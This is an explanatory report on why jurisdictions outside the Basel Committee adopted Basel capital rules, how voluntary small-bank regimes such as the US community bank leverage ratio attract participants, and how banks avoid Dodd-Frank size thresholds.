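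The index's main limitation is that it records only rules. Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about whether banks or supervisors changed their behaviour. In some countries, behaviour may not have changed. Te Velde's summary of the Oxford case studies describes Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam as cases of "mock compliance", where the rules exist mainly on paper.

### Why a later survey found Basel rules everywhere

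In May 2018, the FSI surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee and found a Basel capital regime in every one. Thirty were still using Basel I, 10 had Basel II and 60 had Basel III. The total is much higher than in 2015, at least partly because *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) counted Basel I, which Jones and Zeitz had left out.

To join the Basel III group, a country needed the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the Basel II methods for measuring risk. It did not need the leverage ratio, which only 16 of the 100 jurisdictions had adopted, or the net stable funding ratio, a requirement for stable long-term funding that only 15 had adopted.

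The survey also counts some single decisions many times. It includes 20 EU countries and three others from the European Economic Area, and all 23 follow EU banking law. Without them, the Basel III group shrinks from 60 of 100 to 37 of 77.

### Why the EU covers every bank

The EU most likely applies the Basel rules to all its banks because of the single market. A bank licensed in one member state can open branches and sell services in the others, so even a small savings bank has the right to become an international one. If the rules covered only banks that already operated abroad, a bank would face new capital requirements when it opened its first foreign branch. Until then, it could hold less capital than a foreign rival competing for the same borrowers.

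The Basel standards also leave each country to decide which of its banks are international. In a common market, a government could help its own banks by defining the term narrowly, which it could not do if the rules applied to every bank.

The drawback is that rules designed for complex banks also apply to many simple ones, though European law softens this with exemptions. In 26 European countries, a bank whose trading book is normally below 5% of its assets and below €15 million does not have to calculate a separate capital charge for market risk. Nearly all of these countries require the bank to treat the trading book's assets as ordinary credit risks instead.

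### One modified rule or several tiers

Almost every country that borrowed the Basel rules changed them. Hohl and colleagues found changes to the capital regime in 97 of their 100 jurisdictions:

- 55 made the same changes for every bank.
- 24 exempted banks from a particular requirement if they met some condition, nearly always a small trading book. All but one of these countries were European.
- Five sorted their banks into groups and gave each group its own regime. One of them, for instance, lets banks with an insignificant market share stay on Basel I while the rest follow Basel III.
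- 13 combined these methods.

One modified version of the Basel rules for all banks makes sense in a country where even the largest bank is simple by international standards. It can be stricter than the original in one respect and lighter in another. Of the 30 jurisdictions using Basel I, 26 did not require a capital charge for market risk, but 17 set the minimum capital ratio above 8%, in some cases as high as 15%.

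Zamil, who co-wrote the survey, suggests that governments mix lighter and stricter rules partly because they want other countries to recognise their regulation as sound. The Basel Committee's guidance also supports such a mix. Speaking as the Committee's Secretary General in *Just get it done*, Esho (2025) explains that simpler rules should be more conservative to make up for measuring risk less precisely.

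Separate tiers are more common in richer countries. The World Bank and the Basel Consultative Group, the Committee's outreach arm, sent a questionnaire to 179 jurisdictions in 2020 and received 90 usable replies. According to the World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021), more than 80% of respondents used modified rules for at least part of their financial system, and about half of those had tiers. None of the low-income or South Asian respondents did. Tiers take work because officials have to choose thresholds, justify them to the banks placed in a stricter tier, and keep track of which banks belong in each.

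These percentages are not comparable with the FSI's because the 2020 survey included members of the Basel Committee and covered more than capital rules. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries also made up only about a quarter of its sample. Esho's more recent figures cover only member jurisdictions, over 80% of which had the final Basel III rules on credit and operational risk in force by late 2025.

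### Ready-made rules and the capacity to use them

Convenience is one reason governments adopt Basel rules that they had no part in writing and have no duty to follow. Designing bank regulation from scratch is expensive, and officials take the blame if their own rules fail in a crisis. If they followed international practice instead, they can point out that everyone else did too.

This explanation suits Basel I, which was 30 pages long. Basel II ran to more than 300 pages and Basel III to more than 600, so a regulator now needs considerable skill just to use the ready-made version. Jones and Zeitz found that weaker regulators tended to borrow less, whereas we would expect them to borrow more if saving effort were still the main motive.

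Researchers compared 115 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee in 2008 for Basel II, and 100 in 2015 for Basel III. Because data were scarce, they generally tested one explanation at a time while holding constant the depth of the financial sector, measured by private credit as a share of GDP. Depth was the most reliable predictor of adoption. A difference of one standard deviation, about 39% of GDP, was associated with adopting roughly two more components of Basel II, but only 0.31 more of Basel III. A similar difference in the quality of a country's regulation was associated with adopting one more component of Basel II and had no clear association with adoption of Basel III.

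The number of supervisors per bank made no visible difference, but that may be due to poor data. China reported 16,546 banking supervisors and New Zealand seven, so countries probably understood the question differently. Jones and Zeitz present the regressions as a check on whether their explanations are plausible. The regressions can't support much more than that, because countries with deep financial sectors differ from others in more ways than the regressions can account for.

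### How the second study measures influence between countries

Two countries can be equally open to foreign banks and still face quite different influences from them. Madagascar and Colombia each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the US, which had all made considerable progress with Basel II. Madagascar's came from France and also from Mauritius and Mali, which had adopted much less of it. Colombia had introduced six components of Basel II, and Madagascar had introduced one.

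*Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) tests whether this pattern is general. It uses a spatial-lag model, which estimates how much a country's choices follow those of the countries linked to it. Despite the name, the model uses these links rather than physical distance.

Suppose the link is that a country's banks have subsidiaries abroad. For each country, the researchers list the places where its banks operate and average the number of Basel II components that those places had adopted a year earlier. They then estimate:

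components adopted = constant + ρ × average among linked countries + effects of other factors

The other factors include region, financial depth, corruption and recent agreements with the IMF. The main estimate, ρ (rho), is how many more components a country tends to have when the average among its linked countries is one higher. If one country's banks operate in four countries with eight, six, two and zero components, its linked countries average four. If a second country's linked countries average six and ρ is 0.57, the model predicts that the second country will have about 1.1 more components than the first, provided they are otherwise alike. The number of links doesn't matter, so a single link to a country with ten components has a larger predicted effect than five links to countries with two each.

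Jones and Zeitz did this for four kinds of financial link and for trade as a comparison. If countries simply copied whoever they did business with, trade should show an effect too. The table gives ρ from the models that include all the links together.

| Linked countries | 2008 (96 countries outside the Committee) | 2013 (65 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Home countries of its foreign banks | No clear effect | Almost statistically significant |
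| Countries where its own banks operate | 0.57 | No clear effect |
| Fellow members of regulators' networks | 1.09 | No clear effect |
| Countries with the same credit rating | No clear effect | 0.28 |
| Main trading partners | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The results changed a lot in five years. In 2009 the Committee admitted Brazil, China, South Korea and others, whose banks were active abroad. Jones and Zeitz think the smaller economies left outside cared more about attracting investors. That may be right, but the second sample is also a third smaller, which makes any effect harder to detect. The blanks in the 2013 column are therefore weak evidence that an influence had disappeared.

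The model also cannot fully separate influence from resemblance, because linked countries may adopt the same rules simply because they face the same problems. Using the previous year's figures only partly deals with this. The estimate of 1.09 for regulators' networks calls for particular caution, since it implies that a country more than matches any difference in its peers' average, which is hard to explain by imitation alone.

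### Banks that cross borders

A foreign bank's subsidiary answers to the local supervisor, while its parent answers to the supervisor at home. If the two supervisors use different rules, the bank must keep two sets of reports, so it has a reason to lobby the host country to adopt the rules it already follows. It may also gain an advantage if local competitors struggle with the cost of complying. Supervisors also have a reason to want shared rules, since they need to discuss the same bank with each other. Vietnamese regulators wanted Basel II as a "common language" for talking to the home supervisors of foreign banks entering the country.

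The contrast between Colombia and Madagascar is striking, but it illustrates the influence of foreign banks, which has the weakest statistical support of the financial links. In the first study, the share of a country's banking assets held by foreign banks was not associated with adoption. In the second, the rules in those banks' home countries seemed to matter in 2008 when considered alone, but the effect weakened once the model included the other links.

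The evidence is better for banks moving in the other direction. The Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if its home authorities supervise the whole group comprehensively, and EU member states can restrict banks whose home rules fall short of European standards. Neither the US nor the EU formally required Basel II of foreign banks, but officials in both commonly used it as a reference point from 2007. A government could therefore make it easier for its banks to expand abroad by adopting it. In the 1990s, Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I largely because they feared that foreign markets would close to banks that did not comply.

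In their first study, Jones and Zeitz found that jurisdictions with at least one bank operating abroad had 1.15 more components of Basel II in 2008, and 0.76 more of Basel III in 2015, than otherwise similar jurisdictions. Their second study also found an effect for 2008, but it disappeared when they re-estimated the model with a method that handles mutual influence better. To use that method, they had to either add the Committee's own members to the analysis or ignore links with them. As Jones and Zeitz argue, either change could hide a real effect, but the finding is still less secure than it first appears.

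The data also cover only the places where banks already operate, not those they hope to enter, so they can't be used to tell whether a government adopted Basel II to get its banks into a market or to make supervision easier once they were there. Either way, this motive is probably weak in a country whose banks all operate only at home.

### Regulators' networks, investors and the IMF

Jones and Zeitz count twelve regional and specialist networks in which banking supervisors meet regularly, including one for French-speaking countries and another for Islamic finance. Members compare experiences of applying the Basel rules, and a regulator who has done nothing may feel embarrassed. Regulators in the West African Economic and Monetary Union planned an ambitious adoption of Basel II and III, with encouragement from their peers and the IMF. The region's banks did little business abroad and showed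 little enthusiasm for the plan, so pressure from banks cannot explain a case like this.

The statistical effect of networks is large in 2008 and, unlike the effect of banks abroad, it remains under the alternative method. But the model cannot show whether regulators learn from each other or merely imitate. The data look the same whether an official copies a rule because it worked in a neighbouring country or to look respectable.

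Competition for investors spreads Basel rules through reputation. Investors find it hard to judge a bank's health from outside, so a familiar standard can reassure them, and a country may not want to be without one its rivals have. The credit rating agency Fitch said Colombian banks trailed international peers because Colombia had not fully aligned with Basel III. A leading banker in Ghana argued that his country must not be "left behind" by Nigeria and others in attracting capital.

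To test this, Jones and Zeitz treat countries with the same government credit rating as competitors, on the theory that investors compare countries with similar risks. The effect is clear in 2013, when countries whose competitors had adopted three more components on average had themselves adopted about 0.8 more. It also appears in three of the four models that use the alternative method. But countries with the same rating are also alike in other ways, which may again explain some of the effect.

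Supervisors' answers to the 2020 survey support the idea that reputation matters. Some whose rules were stricter than Basel requires said they wanted to help their banks keep correspondent accounts, the accounts at foreign banks used for international payments. Respondents from low-income countries also mentioned better credit ratings.

The influence of the IMF and the World Bank depended on the accord. Both consistently recommended Basel I and the Core Principles, and earlier research links involvement with the IMF to the spread of Basel I. Their advice on Basel II and III varied. Belize told the FSI that it was not implementing Basel II on the direct advice of the IMF, while in French-speaking West Africa the IMF strongly favoured it. These opposite effects could cancel out in an average across countries. Jones and Zeitz did not expect a general pattern, and their findings about financial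 links hold when they control for recent IMF agreements. Te Velde likewise concludes that international lenders and global banks applied less direct pressure than people had assumed.

### Why simple components spread and models did not

By 2015, 66 jurisdictions in the first study had adopted some of Basel II's capital requirements, and 59 of them had adopted its credit risk rules. Only 19 let banks use their own models for any type of risk, a number that had not risen since 2010. Hohl and colleagues later counted 40 countries that allowed models, but 25 of them were European, and most European countries in the survey follow EU law. Outside Europe, only 15 of 67 countries allowed models.

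Banks' own risk models are much harder to supervise than standard risk weights. Suppose a business loan of 1 million has a standard risk weight of 100%. At a minimum ratio of 8%, the bank needs 80,000 of capital, and an inspector can check this in a minute. If the bank's own model produces a weight of 50%, it needs only 40,000. The inspector must then judge whether the bank has honestly estimated how likely the borrower is to default and, under the advanced version, how much the bank would lose in a default. Supervisors often compare such estimates with outside credit ratings, but in many poor countries few companies are rated. A supervisor must also be able to withdraw a powerful bank's permission to use its own model if the model is inadequate.

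Demand for models was weaker too. In the Committee's member countries, Basel II cut required capital by close to 30% for some of the largest banks, mainly because it let them use models. Big banks in Brazil, India and South Africa lobbied for the same treatment, but few people would have asked for it in a country without such banks. The first study's regressions fit both explanations, since countries were more likely to allow models if a few banks dominated the system and if their regulation was better.

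Adoption of Basel III's components was less closely linked to their simplicity. The table shows what each component involves and how many of the 41 adopters had it in 2015.

| Component | Adopters | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| New definition of capital | 34 | Stricter limits on what counts |
| Capital conservation buffer | 24 | An extra 2.5% of risk-weighted assets |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 21 | Checking that banks can obtain enough safe, liquid assets |
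| Countercyclical buffer | 16 | Spotting a credit boom before it ends |
| Rules for banks important at home | 15 | Identifying them and setting higher requirements |
| Leverage ratio | 13 | Dividing capital by total exposures |
| Counterparty credit risk | 10 | Measuring exposures from derivatives and similar deals |
| Rules for globally important banks | 1 | Having such a bank to supervise |

The leverage ratio is one of the simplest items but one of the least adopted. It was new in 2015, and by 2018 only 16 of 100 jurisdictions had it, compared with 54 for the more demanding liquidity coverage ratio. One reason is that the EU at the time only required banks to report their leverage. Another may be that the ratio makes little difference to simple banks. A leverage minimum of 3% requires more capital than a risk-based minimum of 8% only when a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%. The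 example bank had an average weight of 52%, so the risk-based rule already required more. The absence of a leverage ratio matters more in the 40 countries that allowed models, because models can lower the average weight. Only six of those countries had adopted the ratio, although 24 European ones had a different limit on how far models could reduce capital.

The components that spread furthest may also have required little change. Banks in many developing countries already held more capital than the Basel minimum, either because national rules were stricter or because business was volatile. In a 2011 World Bank survey of regulators outside the Committee, only 15% said that Basel II had significantly affected their banks' capital. Jones and Zeitz also found no relationship between how much capital a country's banks held and how much of Basel it adopted, which suggests that the cost of raising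 capital did not hold governments back. The lack of a relationship also makes a high adoption score weak evidence of safer banks.

### Did the rules fit?

Critics argue that Basel II and III burden poor countries with rules designed to solve other countries' problems. *Mind the Gap*, a Global Solutions Initiative policy brief by researchers who led the Oxford project, makes this case in some detail. The complaint is that the rules are too complex and poorly suited to these countries, not that they are too strict, since most of these countries already required more capital than Basel III does.

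Basel III covers the risks of derivatives and of borrowing from wholesale investors, which matter little to a bank that takes deposits and makes loans. Swings in commodity prices or foreign capital can be far more dangerous to such a bank, and the rules may not address them adequately. Working on Basel III also takes officials away from more basic tasks, and banks can often hire the best ones by offering higher pay. If risk weights for small firms are too high, banks could lend to them less, even though a portfolio of many small loans may be safer than a few big ones. Moving to a newer standard can also threaten weaker banks. Nigerian regulators hesitated for this reason when the country's large banks, which wanted to expand abroad, pressed for Basel II and III.

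A critic could reply that nobody made these countries adopt the rules. A government outside the Committee can take the parts it likes and rewrite the rest, and the surveys show that many do. The Philippines, for instance, changed the risk weights for loans to small and medium-sized firms so that banks would keep lending to them. In 2011, the Financial Stability Board, the World Bank and the IMF advised countries with limited capacity and little international exposure to meet the Core Principles first and move to the advanced capital standards at their own pace.

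*Mind the Gap* agrees that countries should select and adapt the rules, but argues that this is not enough. If investors and foreign supervisors treat Basel III as a mark of quality, a government that adopts it slowly hurts its reputation, whatever the official advice. Adapting the rules also takes skill, and the regulators who must do it have the least staff. The brief proposes that the Committee write simpler versions itself. The Committee did this once, in Basel II, with a simplified method for credit risk meant for developing countries, but had not updated it for Basel III when the brief appeared.

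The findings on networks and competition for capital suggest that the critics are right about the pressure, but it is less clear how much harm the rules have done. In the 2020 survey, about 45% of the jurisdictions with modified rules thought these had materially helped stability, and none reported damage. But those were supervisors judging their own work, fewer than a quarter had carried out any assessment, and no low-income country had. Global Solutions Initiative itself calls for more research on the most serious charge, that the rules divert credit from small firms and poorer borrowers.

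## What small banks do when they may choose their rules

The spread of Basel rules to poorer countries mostly reflects what governments decided. It is easier to learn what small banks want where regulators let them choose between two sets of rules, as American regulators have since 2020. According to Mondaq's *Leverage Ratio Reform For Community Banks Proposed By Federal Regulators*, nearly all of the more than 4,000 US banks were already subject to much of a capital rulebook over 250 pages long. American community banks are therefore choosing whether to leave Basel-style rules, not whether to adopt them.

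### How the community bank leverage ratio works

In 2018 Congress told the federal banking agencies to create a simpler capital test for small banks, with a requirement between 8% and 10%. The agencies set it at 9%, and lowered it to 8% from July 2026. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule*, a bank can now opt in if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its total assets are below $10 billion.
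- Its leverage ratio is above 8%.
- Its off-balance-sheet exposures, such as promises to lend, are at most 25% of its assets.
- Its trading assets and liabilities are at most 5% of its assets.
- It is not one of the "advanced approaches" banks, a category meant for the largest.

Only tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, counts towards this leverage ratio. A bank opts in or out through its regular financial report.

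A bank that opts in no longer has to calculate or report risk-based capital ratios. The agencies treat it as meeting every capital requirement, as well as the capital ratios for "well capitalised", the top category they use to decide when to intervene.

In return, the bank gives up the chance to hold less capital. Take the small bank from the earlier example, with assets of 100 million, weighted assets of 52 million and no capital other than equity. To count as well capitalised under the ordinary rules, it would need the largest of these amounts:

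- tier 1 capital of 8% of weighted assets, or 4.16 million
- total capital of 10% of weighted assets, or 5.2 million
- tier 1 capital of 5% of total assets, or 5 million

So 5.2 million would be enough. Under the simpler test, the bank would need more than 8 million, or more than 9 million until July 2026. The agencies compared the new 8% requirement with the ordinary tier 1 requirement, which is also 8% but of weighted assets. The simpler test was less demanding for only five of the 1,768 eligible organisations that had not opted in, because few small banks have weighted assets larger than their total assets.

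A bank that stops meeting one of the conditions has a grace period of four quarters. If its leverage ratio falls to 7.6% at the end of March 2027, for example, the bank can keep using the simpler test in its reports for March, June, September and December. If it still falls short at the end of March 2028, it must go back to risk-based rules. But it must go back at once if its ratio falls to 7% or less, if the breach results from a merger, or if it has already used the grace period in eight of the previous 20 quarters. Before July 2026 the grace period lasted two quarters, and the ratio had to stay above 8%.

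### Who opted in

In mid-2025, 84% of community banking organisations qualified, and 48% of those, or about 40% of all community banking organisations, had opted in. These figures generally count a group of affiliated banks as one organisation.

Smaller banks were more likely to opt in. Among qualifying organisations, 53% of those with less than $1 billion in assets had done so, compared with 28% of those with between $1 billion and $10 billion. Participation also rose with capital. The table counts individual banks that met the conditions on size and activities.

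| Leverage ratio | Banks | Opted in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10% | 869 | 272 | 31% |
| 10–11% | 755 | 322 | 43% |
| 11–12% | 547 | 263 | 48% |
| Above 12% | 1,467 | 838 | 57% |

The number of banks using the community bank leverage ratio has changed little. S&P Global (2021) counted just over 1,800 in the third quarter of 2021, when the requirement was temporarily 8.5%. S&P Global's *Over 1,700 banks adopt community bank leverage ratio reporting standard in Q3* (2023) reports 1,707 two years later, and the agencies' figure for mid-2025 is 1,716.

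The number of banks using the simpler test stays steady, though some join and others leave. In the third quarter of 2023, 51 banks opted in and 36 left. Only 17 of the 51 were opting in for the first time, so two-thirds had used the test before.

### Why about half stay out

Risk-based rules are the default, so a bank stays under them if it prefers them or if it never considers the alternative. Staying is therefore weaker evidence of what a bank wants than opting in, which requires a decision and means accepting a higher capital requirement to get simpler rules. Because the default requires less capital, staying also does not show that a bank wants to be held to a higher standard.

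Many banks probably stay out through inertia, but some have clearly opted in and later left. The agencies studied about 2,155 banks that opted in between early 2020 and mid-2025, several hundred more than were taking part at the end of that period. Some of those no longer taking part will have merged or closed, and others must have gone back to risk-based rules.

Some banks stayed out because they feared having to switch back. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Regulatory Update* (2026), they said that the two-quarter grace period was too short and that moving in and out was hard to manage. Their concern was reasonable, since 78 of the 210 participating banks that entered the grace period between the second quarter of 2022 and the end of 2024 failed at least once to recover in time. With four quarters, 28 of those 78 could have stayed in. Some participants kept their old record-keeping systems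 running in case they needed them again, which defeats much of the purpose of opting in.

This fear would also explain why banks just above the requirement were less likely to join, but it does not explain why 43% of banks with ratios above 12% stayed out. With the requirement at 9%, such a bank would fall short only if it lost at least a quarter of its capital, or grew by a third without adding any. About a third of all the qualifying banks that stayed out had ratios above 12%.

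Some banks may stay out because opting in saves them too little. The agencies estimated in 2020 that preparing the quarterly report would take about 3.5 hours less, mainly because of the simpler test. That figure was an average over all banks and assumed that 60% would opt in. If only those banks saved time, each would save about six hours a quarter. Reporting is only part of the cost of risk-based rules, and a bank that can shut down a whole system or cancel a software contract might save much more. But if a bank's software already produces the ratios easily, six hours may not justify a board meeting. The saving also matters less to a larger bank, which fits the low participation among banks with more than $1 billion in assets.

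The proposal for the 2026 changes mentioned another possible complaint, that the 9% requirement was badly calibrated. The requirement excluded the 480 banks with ratios between 8% and 9%, but it is a less convincing explanation for why banks that already qualified did not opt in. At the end of 2022, a sample of qualifying organisations that had not opted in had a combined leverage ratio of 14.74%, slightly higher than the 13.47% of a sample of participating banks.

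Examiners might want to see risk-based ratios even when the rules don't require them. One commenter on the 2026 changes asked the agencies to forbid this. The agencies replied that participating banks do not have to calculate the ratios and that it has not been their policy to demand a plan for returning to them, but they did not add an explicit ban. The request suggests that the commenter was worried, but it isn't evidence that examiners demand the ratios. However, if a merger would make a bank ineligible to participate, the bank is generally expected to include projected risk-based ratios in its merger application.

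The evidence on investors is even more indirect. Only 25 of the 165 qualifying holding companies had opted in. Most holding companies with less than $3 billion in assets are exempt from the capital rule, so those counted tend to be larger and may have more outside investors who want familiar ratios. But participation could also be low because larger groups find the paperwork less of a burden.

American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks* reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, wanted to learn more about which banks opt in to the leverage ratio and which don't.

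### What Pappas and colleagues found

*Regulatory Simplification and Bank Lending* (Pappas, Petropoulou and Ongena, 2026), the fullest study of the option, examines which banks join and what happens to their lending. It found that participation was modest and geographically uneven, and that banks switched in and out. Small banks that concentrated on lending were more likely to join, while strong financial performance and compliance costs played only a limited role.

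The finding on compliance costs counts against the agencies' main argument for the option, which is that it reduces those costs. But costs may still matter, because part of the apparent effect of size could come from fixed compliance costs.

Banks that opted in already differed from those that didn't. To study lending, Pappas and colleagues therefore used a predictive model and built a comparison group to represent what the participating banks would have done otherwise. In this comparison, opting in was associated with a 31% increase in the growth rate of small business and farm lending. If a bank's loans would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, a 31% increase would bring that to about 5.2%.

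This growth came from banks that let their spare capital shrink after joining. Participating banks also cut lending about 1.6 times as much as others when unemployment rose by one standard deviation, so borrowers may get more credit in good years and lose more of it in bad ones. Default and loss rates remained low, and the added risk was limited to government-guaranteed loans.

The agencies found a similar change in their own data. In the year after a bank opted in, loans as a share of its assets rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, with no comparable rise in the other years they checked. Neither result fully separates the effect of the rule from the bank's plans. A bank that has decided to lend more may opt in as part of that decision, and researchers can't match banks on intentions that don't show up in the data. Many banks also joined in 2020, so their first year under the simpler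 test was the first year of the pandemic.

### What lowering the requirement may do

The agencies estimate that 95% of community banking organisations qualify with the requirement at 8%, up from 84%. They expect the number of participating banks to rise from 1,716 to 2,039.

The projection assumes that a bank's decision depends on how far its leverage ratio exceeds the requirement. When the requirement was 9%, a bank with a ratio of 9.5% was half a point above it, and 31% of such banks opted in. Now that the requirement is 8%, the same bank is 1.5 points above it, and 43% of banks with that margin previously opted in. Applying 43% to all 869 banks with ratios between 9% and 10% gives 371 participants instead of 272. Repeating this for each group adds 323 banks, of which 129 are newly eligible, 189 could have joined before, and a few would be in the grace period. Even if the projection is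 right, about half of the eligible banks will stay out.

The agencies call the estimate imprecise. Its main weakness is that well-capitalised banks may join for reasons other than a larger margin. If they join because they are small and simple, a lower requirement will persuade few of the banks that already qualified. The estimate also leaves out the longer grace period, which could attract more banks, and a separate proposal to reduce risk-based capital requirements, which could persuade some to stay under those requirements.

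Congress had the requirement cut once before, to 8% during the pandemic, and 141 more banks opted in between the first and second quarters of 2020. The number of participating banks fell by 194 between the end of 2020 and early 2022, by which time the requirement was back at 9%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the option was new, the cut was temporary and the economy was in turmoil.

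So far, the evidence from after the 2026 change shows only which banks are eligible to opt in. Walker (2026), in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*, calculated from balance sheets for the end of June that the lower requirement made 348 more banks eligible and left only 60 community banks excluded. The earliest reports that could show whether those banks opted in cover the quarter that ended on 30 September.

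### Small-bank regimes in Switzerland and Britain

The Swiss regime for small banks is also voluntary, but the supervisor, FINMA, must approve each bank that wants to join. According to FINMA's *Supervisory activity by sector*, 56 banks and securities firms were taking part at the end of 2025. That was about 23% of the 245 supervised firms reported in FINMA's *Risk-based supervision for a stable financial market*. This share can't be compared with the American 48%, because the 245 include large banks and others that could not join. The closest American figure is the 40% of all community banks, though it leaves out banks above $10 billion.

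Few banks have joined or left the regime. FINMA's *Transparency regarding exemptions in the small banks regime 2023* (2024) reports that three banks joined and two left in 2023. FINMA's *Further exemptions in the small banks regime are strengthening proportionality* (2025) reports that one joined in 2024 and none left. Two more joined in 2025 and one left. All three departures were voluntary, and FINMA attributes each to growth plans. The regime requires a leverage ratio of at least 8%, so each 100 million of new loans needs another 8 million of capital however safe the loans are, which is expensive for a bank that wants to expand quickly.

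Besides relief from capital calculations, Swiss participants get simpler liquidity rules and exemptions from some supervisory guidance. Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland Banking Regulation* adds that auditors visit them less often. FINMA says the final Basel III reforms have helped keep the regime attractive, because a bank that joins does not have to switch to the revised method of weighting its assets. The option can therefore become more valuable to a small bank if the ordinary rules become more complicated, even when the option itself stays the same.

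Britain's regime is harder to judge because its main part, a set of simplified capital rules, does not take effect until January 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, completed those rules in *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026). The PRA already offered simpler liquidity and disclosure rules. Firms that have joined so far may have wanted that early relief, or may expect to like the capital rules, but they have not yet operated under them.

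An eligible British firm joins by agreeing to a formal change in how the rules apply to it. When the firm belongs to a group, the PRA offers this change only if all the firms in the group are willing and able to agree to similar changes at the same time. In the US, affiliated banks can make different choices.

### Choosing the rules for large banks

The March 2026 proposal for the largest American banks would let any other bank choose the same method of measuring risk. Because the choice would be voluntary, each smaller bank that adopted the method would be a clear case of uptake, and better evidence of a bank's preferences than any of the figures on community banks.

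A small bank that elects the large-bank method does not necessarily want a stricter standard. The method is more complex, but it may produce a lower capital requirement for some portfolios. Suppose it reduced a bank's weighted assets from 52 million to 45 million. A minimum of 8% would then require 3.6 million of capital instead of 4.16 million. If the saving from holding 560,000 less capital exceeded the cost of the extra paperwork, the bank would have a reason to elect the method. A bank whose weighted assets would rise under the method would not elect it. The method would then attract mainly banks whose requirements fell, and total required capital could drop even though more banks were following the more sophisticated standard.

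A bank could also choose the method because it expected to grow large enough to be required to use it, or because investors were more familiar with that method. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to calculate each bank's requirement under both methods before it chose.

### Conservative yet simple

The Basel Committee wants lighter rules for small banks to be "conservative yet simple", and the Financial Stability Institute's *Simple, resilient and proportional* assessed small-bank regimes in six jurisdictions against that aim. A small bank deciding whether to join such a regime has to weigh the simpler rules against their conservatism.

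The six jurisdictions simplify their rules to different degrees, from the EU, which lightens reporting, to the United States and Switzerland, which replace risk-based ratios. China and Britain fall in between. China keeps a risk-based ratio for small banks but removes the capital buffers and the charge for market risk, while setting a higher minimum for common equity. Britain will let eligible banks combine several buffers into one.

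Replacing the whole calculation saves a bank the most money, but only if the bank can safely get rid of its old system. The Institute considers transitional rules essential to keep banks from moving in and out repeatedly. The American experience supports this, since banks that fear having to return to the old system have a reason to pay for both. The Institute also recommends matching each exemption to a relevant condition, such as a limit on trading for banks that need not hold capital against market risk. A bank can check such a condition before it joins and usually controls whether it keeps meeting it.

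A conservative requirement places little burden on a bank that already holds plenty of capital, so the option mostly attracts such banks. The median participating American organisation had a leverage ratio of 11.9% in mid-2025. Their capital also seems to depend little on the exact requirement. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, the requirement rose from 8% to 9%, while the combined leverage ratio of 1,337 participating banks barely moved, from 13.39% to 13.47%. A high participation rate would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had made banks safer.

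Regulators can make the option more attractive by lowering its capital requirement, as the American agencies have done. At 8%, the requirement is still stricter than the ordinary tier 1 requirement for almost every eligible bank. But a leverage ratio doesn't account for risk, so a bank that moves into riskier loans relies heavily on its spare capital for protection. The agencies estimate that the lower requirement would allow existing participants to add $64 billion in assets, or 8.1%, without raising any capital, though they expect that banks may not use all of this room. If Pappas and colleagues are right about which banks drove the earlier growth in lending, the banks most likely to use it are those willing to reduce their spare capital.

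## Avoidance, leakage and failure below the line in banking

A standard with a narrow scope can fail to achieve its purpose even if every covered bank obeys it. Banks near the threshold may stay small to avoid the standard, and borrowers whom covered banks turn away may go to uncovered lenders. An uncovered bank may also fail in a way the standard would have made less likely, and its failure may damage other banks. Researchers have measured the first two effects fairly well. The evidence on the third comes mostly from individual cases, above all Silicon Valley Bank.

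### American banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, and tied many of its requirements to a bank's total assets. A bank with more than $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, set up a risk committee with independent directors and report to a new consumer protection agency. The Act also capped the fees it could charge shops for debit card payments. At $50 billion, a bank had to meet extra capital and liquidity requirements, run more stress tests and write an annual "living will", a plan for winding it up if it failed. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, notes that stricter capital and liquidity rules followed at $250 billion, and mentions anecdotes about banks staying just below the higher thresholds.

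A bank with $9.8 billion in assets therefore had a reason to stop growing. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates on some loans. A bank with little room left to grow would want to use it for its most profitable loans.

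Some of this avoidance is only delay. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* reports that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. That would make sense if much of the cost of crossing is fixed, because a bank that has to pay for stress tests anyway would rather spread the cost over $13 billion in assets than $10.1 billion.

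*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) examines the number of banks of each size. Without a threshold, that number should fall smoothly as size increases. Between 2010 and 2018, however, there were more banks than expected around $10 billion and $50 billion, a pattern economists call bunching. There was no bunching at those sizes before the Dodd-Frank Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion after it, so a general preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern.

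They then used the amount of bunching to estimate how much the rules cost. A bank that would naturally have $10.1 billion in assets gives up very little by shrinking below the threshold, while one that would have $15 billion gives up a lot. Somewhere in between is a bank that doesn't mind either way. The larger that bank's natural size, the more the rules must cost. If s is its natural size divided by the threshold, and the cost works like a tax on profits, their model gives

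tax rate = 1 − (1 + ln s) ÷ s

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the $10 billion threshold, this bank's natural size was about $11 billion. That makes s 1.1 and the tax rate about 0.4%. The precise estimates were 0.41% of annual profits at $10 billion and another 0.11% at $50 billion, where the natural size was about $52 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two together come to about $4.2 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

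Even a mild rule can cause visible avoidance. In the model, a bank has to pay more for deposits as it grows, so the last billion dollars in assets adds hardly any profit, and a cost this small can persuade the bank to give it up.

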